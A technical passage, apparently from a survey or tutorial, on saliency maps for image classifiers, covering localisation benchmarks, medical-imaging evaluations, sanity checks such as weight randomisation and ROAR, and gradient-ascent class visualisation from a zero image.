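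Both papers compare their method with the 2013 approach on the ILSVRC validation set. The last column of this table estimates how often the box was wrong when the correct class was in the top five, using the same calculation as before:

| Network and method | Top-5 localisation error (%) | Top-5 classification error (%) | Wrong box, given the class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, input gradient | 52.6 | 19.5 | 41 |
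| AlexNet, CAM | 52.2 | 26.3 | 35 |
| VGG-16, input gradient | 51.5 | 10.9 | 46 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 46.4 | 10.9 | 40 |
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.1 | 12.2 | 38 |
| GoogLeNet, input gradient | 50.6 | 11.3 | 44 |
| GoogLeNet, CAM | 43.0 | 13.2 | 34 |

CAM gave better boxes on all three networks, though on AlexNet the extra classification errors almost cancelled the gain. The input-gradient boxes were right for only 54–59% of these images, hardly better than the centre baseline's 52.5%. The original 2013 entry seems to have done better, for reasons that are unclear. It may have used a stronger classifier than the paper's, in which case the 35% estimate is too low, or details of the segmentation may have differed.

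### How evaluation choices affected the results

On the ILSVRC test set, CAM's error was 42.9%, 3.5 points below the 2013 method's. Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 37.1% by submitting a mix of tight and loose boxes for the top three classes, a rule they adopted because it helped on the validation set. This rule lowered the error more than the change from gradients to CAM did, and finding it required images with annotated boxes.

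Choe and colleagues found this problem throughout the later literature. Between 2016 and 2019, reported top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs. But researchers had used different thresholds, and many had tuned their settings on annotated images, sometimes on the test set. Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods, using the same annotated validation images for all of them, choosing the best threshold for each, and supplying the correct class. CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets, and the best of the later methods improved on it by 0.2 points. A simple model trained directly on the validation annotations scored 75.7%.

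They also argue that class labels alone aren't enough for the task. If water appears in duck photographs more reliably than ducks' feet do, water is better evidence for "duck" than feet. A map that correctly ranks regions by their evidence will put the water above the feet, so no threshold will separate the duck from its background. A poor localisation score therefore doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful to the network.

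The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), includes one of the few systematic tests of input gradients as localisers. It scores the maps on OpenImages photographs by pixel average precision, which combines the results at every threshold. After heavy blurring, the plain gradient scored 54.8, guided backpropagation 54.2 and integrated gradients 57.5, compared with 60.5 for CAM and 46.7 for the centre baseline. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, even though people tend to find its maps clearer. The paper gives its score as 44.4 in the table and 49.6 in the text. The blurring may already have removed the grain that SmoothGrad is meant to reduce, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse.

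Tuning without any boxes is still difficult. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy dropped significantly when they chose models using only class labels and thresholds using only the image. Using automatically generated boxes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Simonyan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 95% and 30% quantiles, so their method may also have benefited from annotated boxes.

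### Finding lesions in medical images

A doctor may take a bright region on a saliency map as the location of the disease, so localisation errors matter more in medicine. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight saliency methods with networks trained to locate abnormalities. All eight were worse at locating abnormalities than those networks, and each failed at least one of the study's criteria. Most were also less repeatable and reproducible, meaning that their maps changed more when the network was retrained or replaced by one with a different architecture. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation model to locate abnormalities.

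Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. According to their paper, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as expected from its coarse map. Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the classifier was more confident.

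The results can be even worse for 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps for a 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. These ratings came from one radiologist, and the network was the baseline with which the paper compared its own method.

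These averages can hide differences between patients. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions from 751 patients. Dense breast tissue can hide lesions because it looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do. Jaheen trained three types of network to tell malignant from benign lesions and made maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which measures how much the score drops when part of the image is blurred. The study didn't include plain input gradients.

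Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of other breasts. A random point would have been about as likely to fall that close in one group as in the other. But calcifications, which the maps located less well than solid masses, made up 58.7% of lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the gap from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

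Jaheen also compared the average saliency per pixel inside and outside the lesion, on a logarithmic scale where each bit is a factor of two. For instance, if a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 5% of the saliency, it has about four times the background's saliency per pixel, or 2 bits. On this measure, adjustment reduced Grad-CAM's gap from 0.86 to 0.15 bits. Occlusion's gap remained significant at 0.56 bits, mostly because of one of the three networks, but the gap wasn't significant in a further analysis that adjusted each method separately.

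Errors in the maps may not explain all of the remaining gap. When Jaheen replaced the lesion with surrounding tissue, the malignancy score dropped less in dense breasts, so the classifiers seem to have relied less on the lesion there. A map that misses such a lesion could correctly reflect what the classifier used.

### Gradient share in a robot policy

If the object's position is already known, the input gradient can help show how strongly a network's output depends on that object. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *STAR* for a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. STAR is meant to make the movements depend more on the object the robot has to handle. It does not retrain the policy, but changes how its late layers combine information.

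A policy has no class score, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the predicted actions into one vector u and differentiated

s = u · û

where û is the direction of u, held fixed in the backward pass. They then divided the gradient magnitude on the task object by the total over the whole image. If the object's pixels receive 30 units out of 100, for example, the gradient share is 0.3. A uniform map would give a share equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers, so a share of 0.3 means little for an object that fills 30% of the picture.

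The average share was higher with STAR on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as moving household objects. In a masking test, covering the object with the image's average colour also had a larger effect with STAR, changing a late layer's activity by 8.7%, compared with 5.6% without it. Covering a background area of similar size, or the same number of scattered pixels, had roughly half the effect.

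But a larger gradient share didn't reliably make the robot more successful. The average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%, but success fell slightly on three of the five parts, even though the share increased on all five. This may be because s responds only to changes along the direction of the current action. If the robot is moving forward, a pixel that would only turn the movement sideways has a gradient of zero, even though it could determine whether the robot reaches the object.

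## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the network

A localisation score measures how well a map matches the object in the photograph, but a map can outline a dog perfectly even if the network recognised the dog by the grass around it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the pixels that the network uses. Nobody knows which pixels those are in an ordinary photograph, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. A faithful map should change when the network changes, and removing the pixels it marks should change the network's output. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computation, because a method that fails them doesn't need the others.

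### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Work backwards through the network, randomising one more layer each time.
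4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also ran it on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. In a second version, they randomised only one layer.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. A network with random weights can't classify anything, so a method that gives it the same map as the trained network is no use for finding faults in the trained one. The guided backpropagation maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't involve a network. A reader could easily mistake the outline of a bird on such a map for the reason the network answered "bird".

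The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. The bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the pixels stayed in a similar order when ranked by absolute value. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, which puts the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

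*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested integrated gradients with the multiplication left out. Without it, the maps looked random once the top three layers were randomised. Their structural similarity to the original map, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, was about half that of the usual version. But the signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. Only structural similarity separated the two versions, so a claim that a method "passes" needs to include the measure used.

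The choice of random weights seems to matter less for the maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with two different distributions of weights. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that the initialisation affects infidelity, a score of how badly a map predicts the change in output when the input changes.

A more basic weakness is that pure noise passes the test, because a method that draws a new random map every time will show no similarity before and after randomisation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) makes this point and adds that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its original structure. The test therefore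 favours noisy maps, and the plain gradient may do well partly because its maps are noisy.

### Shuffling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, it did no better than chance. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

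The plain gradient and SmoothGrad again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign. The digit remained easy to see in both because MNIST backgrounds are zero, so multiplying by the input removes them. An analyst who saw only these maps might not notice that the network had learned nothing useful.

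This test requires a second training run, whereas randomising the weights takes only a few extra backward passes. But it checks more specifically whether the map is sensitive to the relationship between images and labels, which is what most people want an explanation of. A map could depend on the weights and still be insensitive to that relationship.

### Why guided backpropagation reproduces the image

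Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with random weights made up of a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image whatever the class, while the plain gradient approaches random noise.

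A two-pixel patch shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0), and let each filter have two independent standard normal weights. A unit is active only if its filter's first weight is positive. Among the active filters, the first weight averages 0.80 and the second averages 0, so the average active filter is a fainter copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals from the layer above, so it adds up the active filters with only positive coefficients, and the sum approaches a copy of the patch. The plain gradient adds them with positive and negative coefficients equally often, so the copies cancel and leave only noise.

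The DeconvNet also discards negative signals, but it ignores which units were active, so it averages over all the filters. That average is zero, which means the DeconvNet gives noise in this network too. With max pooling added, it behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the pooling layer mostly selects active units.

Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough for a fairly accurate copy of the input image. The proof is for random weights and doesn't carry over directly to a trained network, but their experiment on a trained VGG-16 is consistent with it. When they switched from the top class for a photograph of a tabby cat to randomly chosen classes, the plain gradient changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

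### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in these tests make it hard for any map to change. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network might too. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle. Similar maps could therefore be due to the images rather than the method.

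They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from that of a random network. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to classify each image as complete or incomplete. In another, some images also contained a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to classify the digit while a second learned to classify the added shape. In a third, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. In the examples they show, the maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlight the relevant object and differ visibly from those of a random network.

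The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warn against. It does show that guided backpropagation isn't completely independent of the network, but it doesn't undo the original failure, since the maps for ordinary photographs still stayed the same while the network lost everything it had learned. Yona and Greenfeld's conclusion about the test itself is more persuasive. Both methods pass on their tasks, so a pass on a well-chosen task is too easy to be a reason for choosing one method over another.

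### Removing pixels without retraining

A map that changes with the network may still mark the wrong pixels. Removal tests check this by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the score or accuracy drops. If the map is faithful, the drop should be larger than when the same number of randomly chosen pixels are deleted.

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing its value, and the replacement can itself reduce a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the values in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Yet a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so they still contained most of the information about the class. The first network failed largely because it had not been trained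 on images like these.

A breast MRI study from September 2026 shows how much this can affect a comparison of methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed image patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. They summarised each method by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, and they repeated the test with different replacements:

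| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White patches | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The black patches had a value far outside the range of the scans, and they reduced the confidence quickly wherever they were placed. This left little room for a good map to do better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, which makes the network skip the patch entirely, all three methods were clearly better than random. The order of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changed with the replacement, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error.

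Comparing maps for one class with maps that aren't specific to any class can also mislead. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over class-independent methods therefore came from being given the class to explain.

The study tested one network, a vision transformer with an accuracy of only 57%, on 116 test scans, and it didn't include plain input gradients. A vision transformer processes an image as a list of patches and can leave some out. A convolutional network can't, so anyone testing one has to choose a replacement value for the removed parts of the image. Running the test with several replacement values, each with its own random baseline, at least shows whether the result depends on that choice.

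### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unnatural images by training a new network on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of values with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
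5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the values removed.

The lower the accuracy, the better the map has found the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each level to average out chance differences, which makes 25 training runs to test one method on one dataset. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the values removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
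|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient, with sign | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The gradient did worse than choosing pixels at random, but this is not strong evidence against saliency maps, because the ranking in the table uses the sign of the derivative. Removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative derivatives, which are probably among the most sensitive in the image. A reverse test by Hooker and colleagues supports this explanation. Keeping only the top 10% of the signed ranking gave an accuracy of 67.63%, against 63.60% for a random 10%, so both ends of the ranking held more information about the class than random pixels did.

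A 2013 saliency map ignores the gradient's sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, which ranks pixels in the same order as their magnitudes, the ranking did only slightly better than a random one. SmoothGrad didn't improve on the plain gradient. On photographs of food, removing 90% of the pixel values by SmoothGrad's signed ranking left accuracy at 83.14%, compared with 84.54% for intact images.

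### What retraining changes

ROAR retrains the network, which makes it a different network from the original. It therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the altered images, whereas faithfulness concerns what the original network used. A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues shows that the two can differ, though they interpret the result in another way. Their data had 16 features, all containing the same kind of distractor, and four of them also contained a signal about the class. They ranked the features in the worst possible order for removal, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed, but with retraining it stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

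Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of retraining. But a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel the distractor, like the noise-cancelling background pixel described earlier. Removing them then hurts the original model, which depended on them, while a retrained model can cancel the distractor using the remaining four. Retraining is the right choice for finding out which features are informative, but it can hide the original network's dependence on uninformative ones.

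Redundancy causes a similar problem. If either of a cat's ears is enough to identify it, a new network can learn from the second ear after the first is removed based on the map. Hooker and colleagues expect a sharp drop in accuracy once the last copy is gone, so they test at several levels of removal.

The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. Suppose a map marks a cat exactly, so that the altered image contains a grey silhouette of the cat. The retrained network could recognise the silhouette, and the accurate map would then get a poor score.

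Rong and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to reduce this leak. It fills in each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the holes harder to see. The altered images are also closer to natural ones, so one can test the original network without retraining it, using a small fraction of the computation.

The shape of the removed region affects the results of both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing random pixels from bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 28.2% when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from their surroundings, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

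Blurring a map can improve its score, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add any information about the network. Song and colleagues applied two filters to nine kinds of map on three datasets at three removal levels, giving 81 comparisons per filter. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Some of the improvements were small.

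They also construct a case where a map with no information about the network gets the better score. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the class equals the first pixel. Depending on the network, half the maps rank the first pixel higher and half the second. Removing the top pixel leaves the class visible in half the images, so the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If every map instead ranks the first pixel higher, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the maps no longer depend on the network.

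This bias probably explains part of why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad score so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered across the image. Song and colleagues suggest reporting how scattered each map is alongside its score. Random blocks about the same size as the patches the map removes would be a fairer baseline than random pixels.

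### Datasets with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind the 2013 map directly, which is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR = accuracy after training on the top k% of pixels − accuracy after training on the bottom k%

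The score is positive if the bright pixels are more informative than the dark ones, and it averages zero for a random map. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient magnitude and averaged the results over five runs.

For simple fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every level below 100%. For standard convolutional networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the dark pixels were better for telling the classes apart than the bright ones. This is compatible with the finding that magnitudes slightly beat a random ranking in ROAR, because ROAR compares the dark pixels that remain with random pixels rather than with the bright ones. DiffROAR also retrains, so the shapes of the two masks may have affected this result.

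To avoid that uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which the informative region is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in half the images. Standard networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the networks' input gradients highlighted both blocks.

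Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by putting the digit in the top block of every image. The gradients then highlighted only that block, as the hypothesis predicts.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simplified version of the dataset, where each image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. A network can classify these images by adding up the first five numbers. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of those five, whichever one is nonzero, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same pattern. When they trained a real network with 10,000 hidden units, it gave all five positions equal weight.

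The gradient is correct here, since writing 0.5 into one of the empty positions would raise the sum. But a large derivative at a pixel doesn't show that the network used that pixel for this image. The empty positions have large derivatives even though they contributed nothing to the score.

### Adversarially trained networks

Networks trained on adversarially altered images, by contrast, had a positive DiffROAR at every level below 100%, and it was larger when the training allowed stronger alterations. On BlockMNIST, their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern.

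The simplified dataset suggests a reason. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35. If the signal is +1, lowering all five numbers by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, and the network picks the wrong class. A network can defend itself by ignoring values between −0.5 and 0.5:

T = Σ [ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.5)]

The same attack then lowers the signal to 0.65, which still counts as positive, and the other four numbers fall in the ignored range. The score drops from 0.5 to 0.15 but stays positive. The gradient of T is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else, so the defence also removes the leakage. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against alterations of this size, its gradients singled out the signal.

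So whether a saliency map can be read as "the pixels the network used" depends on the network as well as the method.

### Stability under small changes

Another quick test is to change the image slightly, confirm that the prediction is the same, and compare the two maps. The three-pixel network used earlier shows how the maps can differ. At the image (1, 1, 1.99) the score is 1.01 and the saliency map is (6, 3, 1). At (1, 1, 2.01) the score is still 1.01, but one more unit is active and the map is (6, 1, 1). No one could see the difference between the two images, but the second pixel of the map has lost two thirds of its brightness.

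With photographs, someone can cause such changes on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2017), who manipulated maps in this way, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who did so with nearly imperceptible changes to the input. This matters most when someone has a motive to mislead, for instance when an auditor relies on maps to check which parts of an image a system uses.

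An unstable map can still be correct. Both maps of the three-pixel network are exact derivatives, and they differ because the score has a corner between the two images. But a reader who takes the map as an account of the whole prediction would get different accounts for two images that look the same. Replacing ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, rounds off the corners and makes the maps harder to manipulate. A method can also be stable without reflecting the network. An edge detector gives steady maps, and a method that always marks the centre of the image gives the same map every time.

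### Whether maps help people

A controlled study can test whether saliency maps help people understand the network by giving them a task with a right answer and comparing their performance with and without maps. The tests above don't measure this, and neither do ratings of how clear a map looks.

The results are mixed but mostly discouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to judge sound and defective classifiers. Participants failed to identify the defective ones from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps helped people learn some of the features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. The researchers used a different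 method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to make their maps, so the result may not apply to plain gradients.

The benefit also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues compared several methods in three situations: spotting a biased classifier, learning the strategy behind a task that untrained people find hard, and understanding a network's mistakes. The maps helped much more in some situations than in others, so a study of one task is weak evidence about how much they help with another.

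### The impossibility theorems

Some failures follow from a method's definition and can be found without an experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and linearity. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorems also assume that the possible models are moderately varied, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

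The conclusion concerns questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the score. In the worst case, no rule that answers such a question from the attributions alone can do better than random guessing. Three scores with a single input x show why:

| Score | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 2 | Complete attribution at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
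| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With a baseline of 0, every complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in all three cases, because x is the only feature and the score rises by 1. The attribution is therefore the same even though a small increase in x raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

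The theorems don't cover the plain gradient because it isn't complete, though it is linear before one takes absolute values. In this example it gives the right answer for all three scores, but it can be wrong about larger changes, as in the three-pixel network. For a question about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again, which is simple and often more accurate.

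### What a passed test supports

For most of these tests, it is easy to think of a map that ignores the network and still does well:

| Test | Claim that a pass supports | Uninformative map that could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or shuffled labels | The map depends on what the network learned | Fresh random noise for every map |
| Removal without retraining | The network's output depends on the marked pixels, for that replacement | A block in the centre of every image |
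| Removal with retraining | The marked pixels hold class information that is hard to recover from the rest | A block in the centre of every image |
| Dataset with a known answer | The method finds the informative region in data of that kind | A fixed region, if the answer is always in the same place |
| Small changes to the image | The map also holds for similar images | The same map for every image |

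Passing several tests is much better evidence than passing one, because each test rules out different maps. Random noise fails the stability test, and a fixed block in the centre fails the randomisation test because it never changes.

If a method passes both tests and beats random blocks in a removal test, that is evidence that its maps depend on the trained network and that the pixels they mark tend to matter more to that network than others do. These average results don't show that the network recognised the dog in a particular photograph by its ears. Supporting that claim would require altering the ears in that photograph in more than one way and checking whether the score for "dog" falls further than it does after similar changes elsewhere.

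## Producing a class visualisation from a zero image

To make a class visualisation, Simonyan and colleagues repeatedly adjust an image using the input gradient, instead of displaying the gradient once. The result doesn't depend on any one photograph, so it can show what the network associates with "lemon" or "ostrich" in general.

### The objective and the loop

Raising the score alone has no natural end. If the score is linear, for example, doubling the contrast of a good image doubles the image's contribution to the score, and doubling it again does the same. Simonyan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, and look for the image I that maximises

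S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the image, and λ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. A value twice as far from zero costs four times as much. The gradient of the whole expression is ∇S_c(I) − 2λI, which gives this procedure:

1. Set every number in I to zero.
2. Run a forward pass in evaluation mode.
3. Run a backward pass from S_c to the input, with the weights fixed, to get ∇S_c(I).
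4. Replace I with I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops rising, or for a set number of steps.
6. Add the training-set mean image to the result and display it.

If the preprocessing also divides each colour channel by a standard deviation, one has to multiply the channel by that value before adding the mean. Some of the resulting values may lie outside the range a screen can show. Clipping them flattens the strongest parts of the picture, while rescaling the whole image keeps those parts but can shift its colour. The 2013 paper doesn't specify which method was used, if either.

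### Why the optimisation starts at zero

Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the training-set mean from each image before training their network, so an array of zeros represents the average training image. The penalty pulls every pixel towards its average value, and the finished picture shows the departures from the average that raise the score. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the penalty as a Gaussian prior, an assumption that plausible images cluster around the mean image. This prior treats the pixels as independent, so it discourages extreme values but not noise.

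Zero corresponds to a different image in other networks. Many pretrained ImageNet networks subtract one average per colour channel, so zero is a flat grey (about 124, 116 and 104 for red, green and blue). If a network takes raw pixel values, zero is black and the penalty pulls the picture towards black.

When the starting image is all zeros, every position in a first-layer feature map receives the same value, the filter's constant term (its bias). Each ReLU map is therefore on everywhere or off everywhere, and filters that are off contribute nothing to the first gradient. In the three-pixel network used earlier, the ReLUs receive 0, −3 and 0 at the zero image. The derivative of ReLU at 0 is usually taken to be 0, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Adding a little random noise to the starting image avoids this problem.

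The 2013 network's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so its gradient can vary across the image even when the image is uniform. In a network that averages its last feature maps over all positions, little except the padding at the borders distinguishes one part of a uniform image from another, so starting from a zero image probably works less well.

*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes the 2013 optimisation as starting from random noise. Vedaldi co-wrote both papers, but the 2013 paper explicitly gives the zero image as the starting point and is the better authority on its own method.

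### A linear score

For a linear score w · I + b, one can find the best image directly. The gradient of the objective is w − 2λI, which is zero at

I* = w/(2λ)

The visualisation is a picture of the weights, and λ determines only its contrast. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to I* by the same factor:

I_new − I* = (1 − 2λη)(I_old − I*)

With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the best image is w itself, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by 0.9. After 10 steps, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the distance remains, and after 22 steps about 10% remains. Every intermediate image is the final one at lower contrast, so stopping early does no harm if one rescales the image for display.

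The same formula shows what other step sizes do when λ = 0.5:

| Step size η | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | Covers only 1% of the distance in 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Covers 65% in 10 steps |
| 1 | 0 | Reaches the best image in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Overshoots each time, but the distance halves |
| 2 | −1 | Alternates between 0 and 2w forever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | Moves further away with every step |

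The product λη determines how quickly the process approaches the best image. Halving λ doubles that image's distance from the zero image and, unless η rises to compensate, also slows the approach.

### What changes in a deep network

At the zero image the penalty's gradient, 2λI, is zero. The first step therefore gives η∇S_c(0), the input gradient at the mean image multiplied by the step size. Taking the largest absolute value across colour channels at each pixel would turn it into the saliency map of the mean image. With a linear score, later steps only strengthen this pattern. In a deep network, changes to the image can switch ReLUs on or off and so change the gradient.

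A score with two pixels is enough to show the effect:

S = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

At (0, 0) the ReLU is off and the gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map marks only the first pixel. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the first pixel rises towards 1 while the second stays at 0. After seven steps the image is (0.52, 0), which switches the ReLU on. The gradient of the score becomes (3, 2), the second pixel starts to rise, and the image approaches (3, 2). The second pixel ends up two thirds as strong as the first, although the initial saliency map did not mark it.

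With λ = 2, the same loop stops at (0.25, 0), before the ReLU switches on. The image (0.75, 0.5) is better, with an objective of 0.625 compared with 0.125, and the loop would reach it from a start at (1, 1). But (0.25, 0) is a local optimum, meaning that every small change to it lowers the objective, so gradient steps can't leave it. A deep network has far more ReLUs than this example, and Simonyan and colleagues claim only a local optimum for their pictures.

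The example also shows that in a deep network λ affects more than contrast. If λ is too large, the image stays close to the mean and may never activate the units that respond to the class's larger features. If λ is too small, pixel values can grow far beyond those of any photograph. The step size also matters. If it is too small, the image is still close to its starting point when the run ends. If it is too large, the image moves past the region where the gradient was accurate, so the score can fall or fluctuate between steps.

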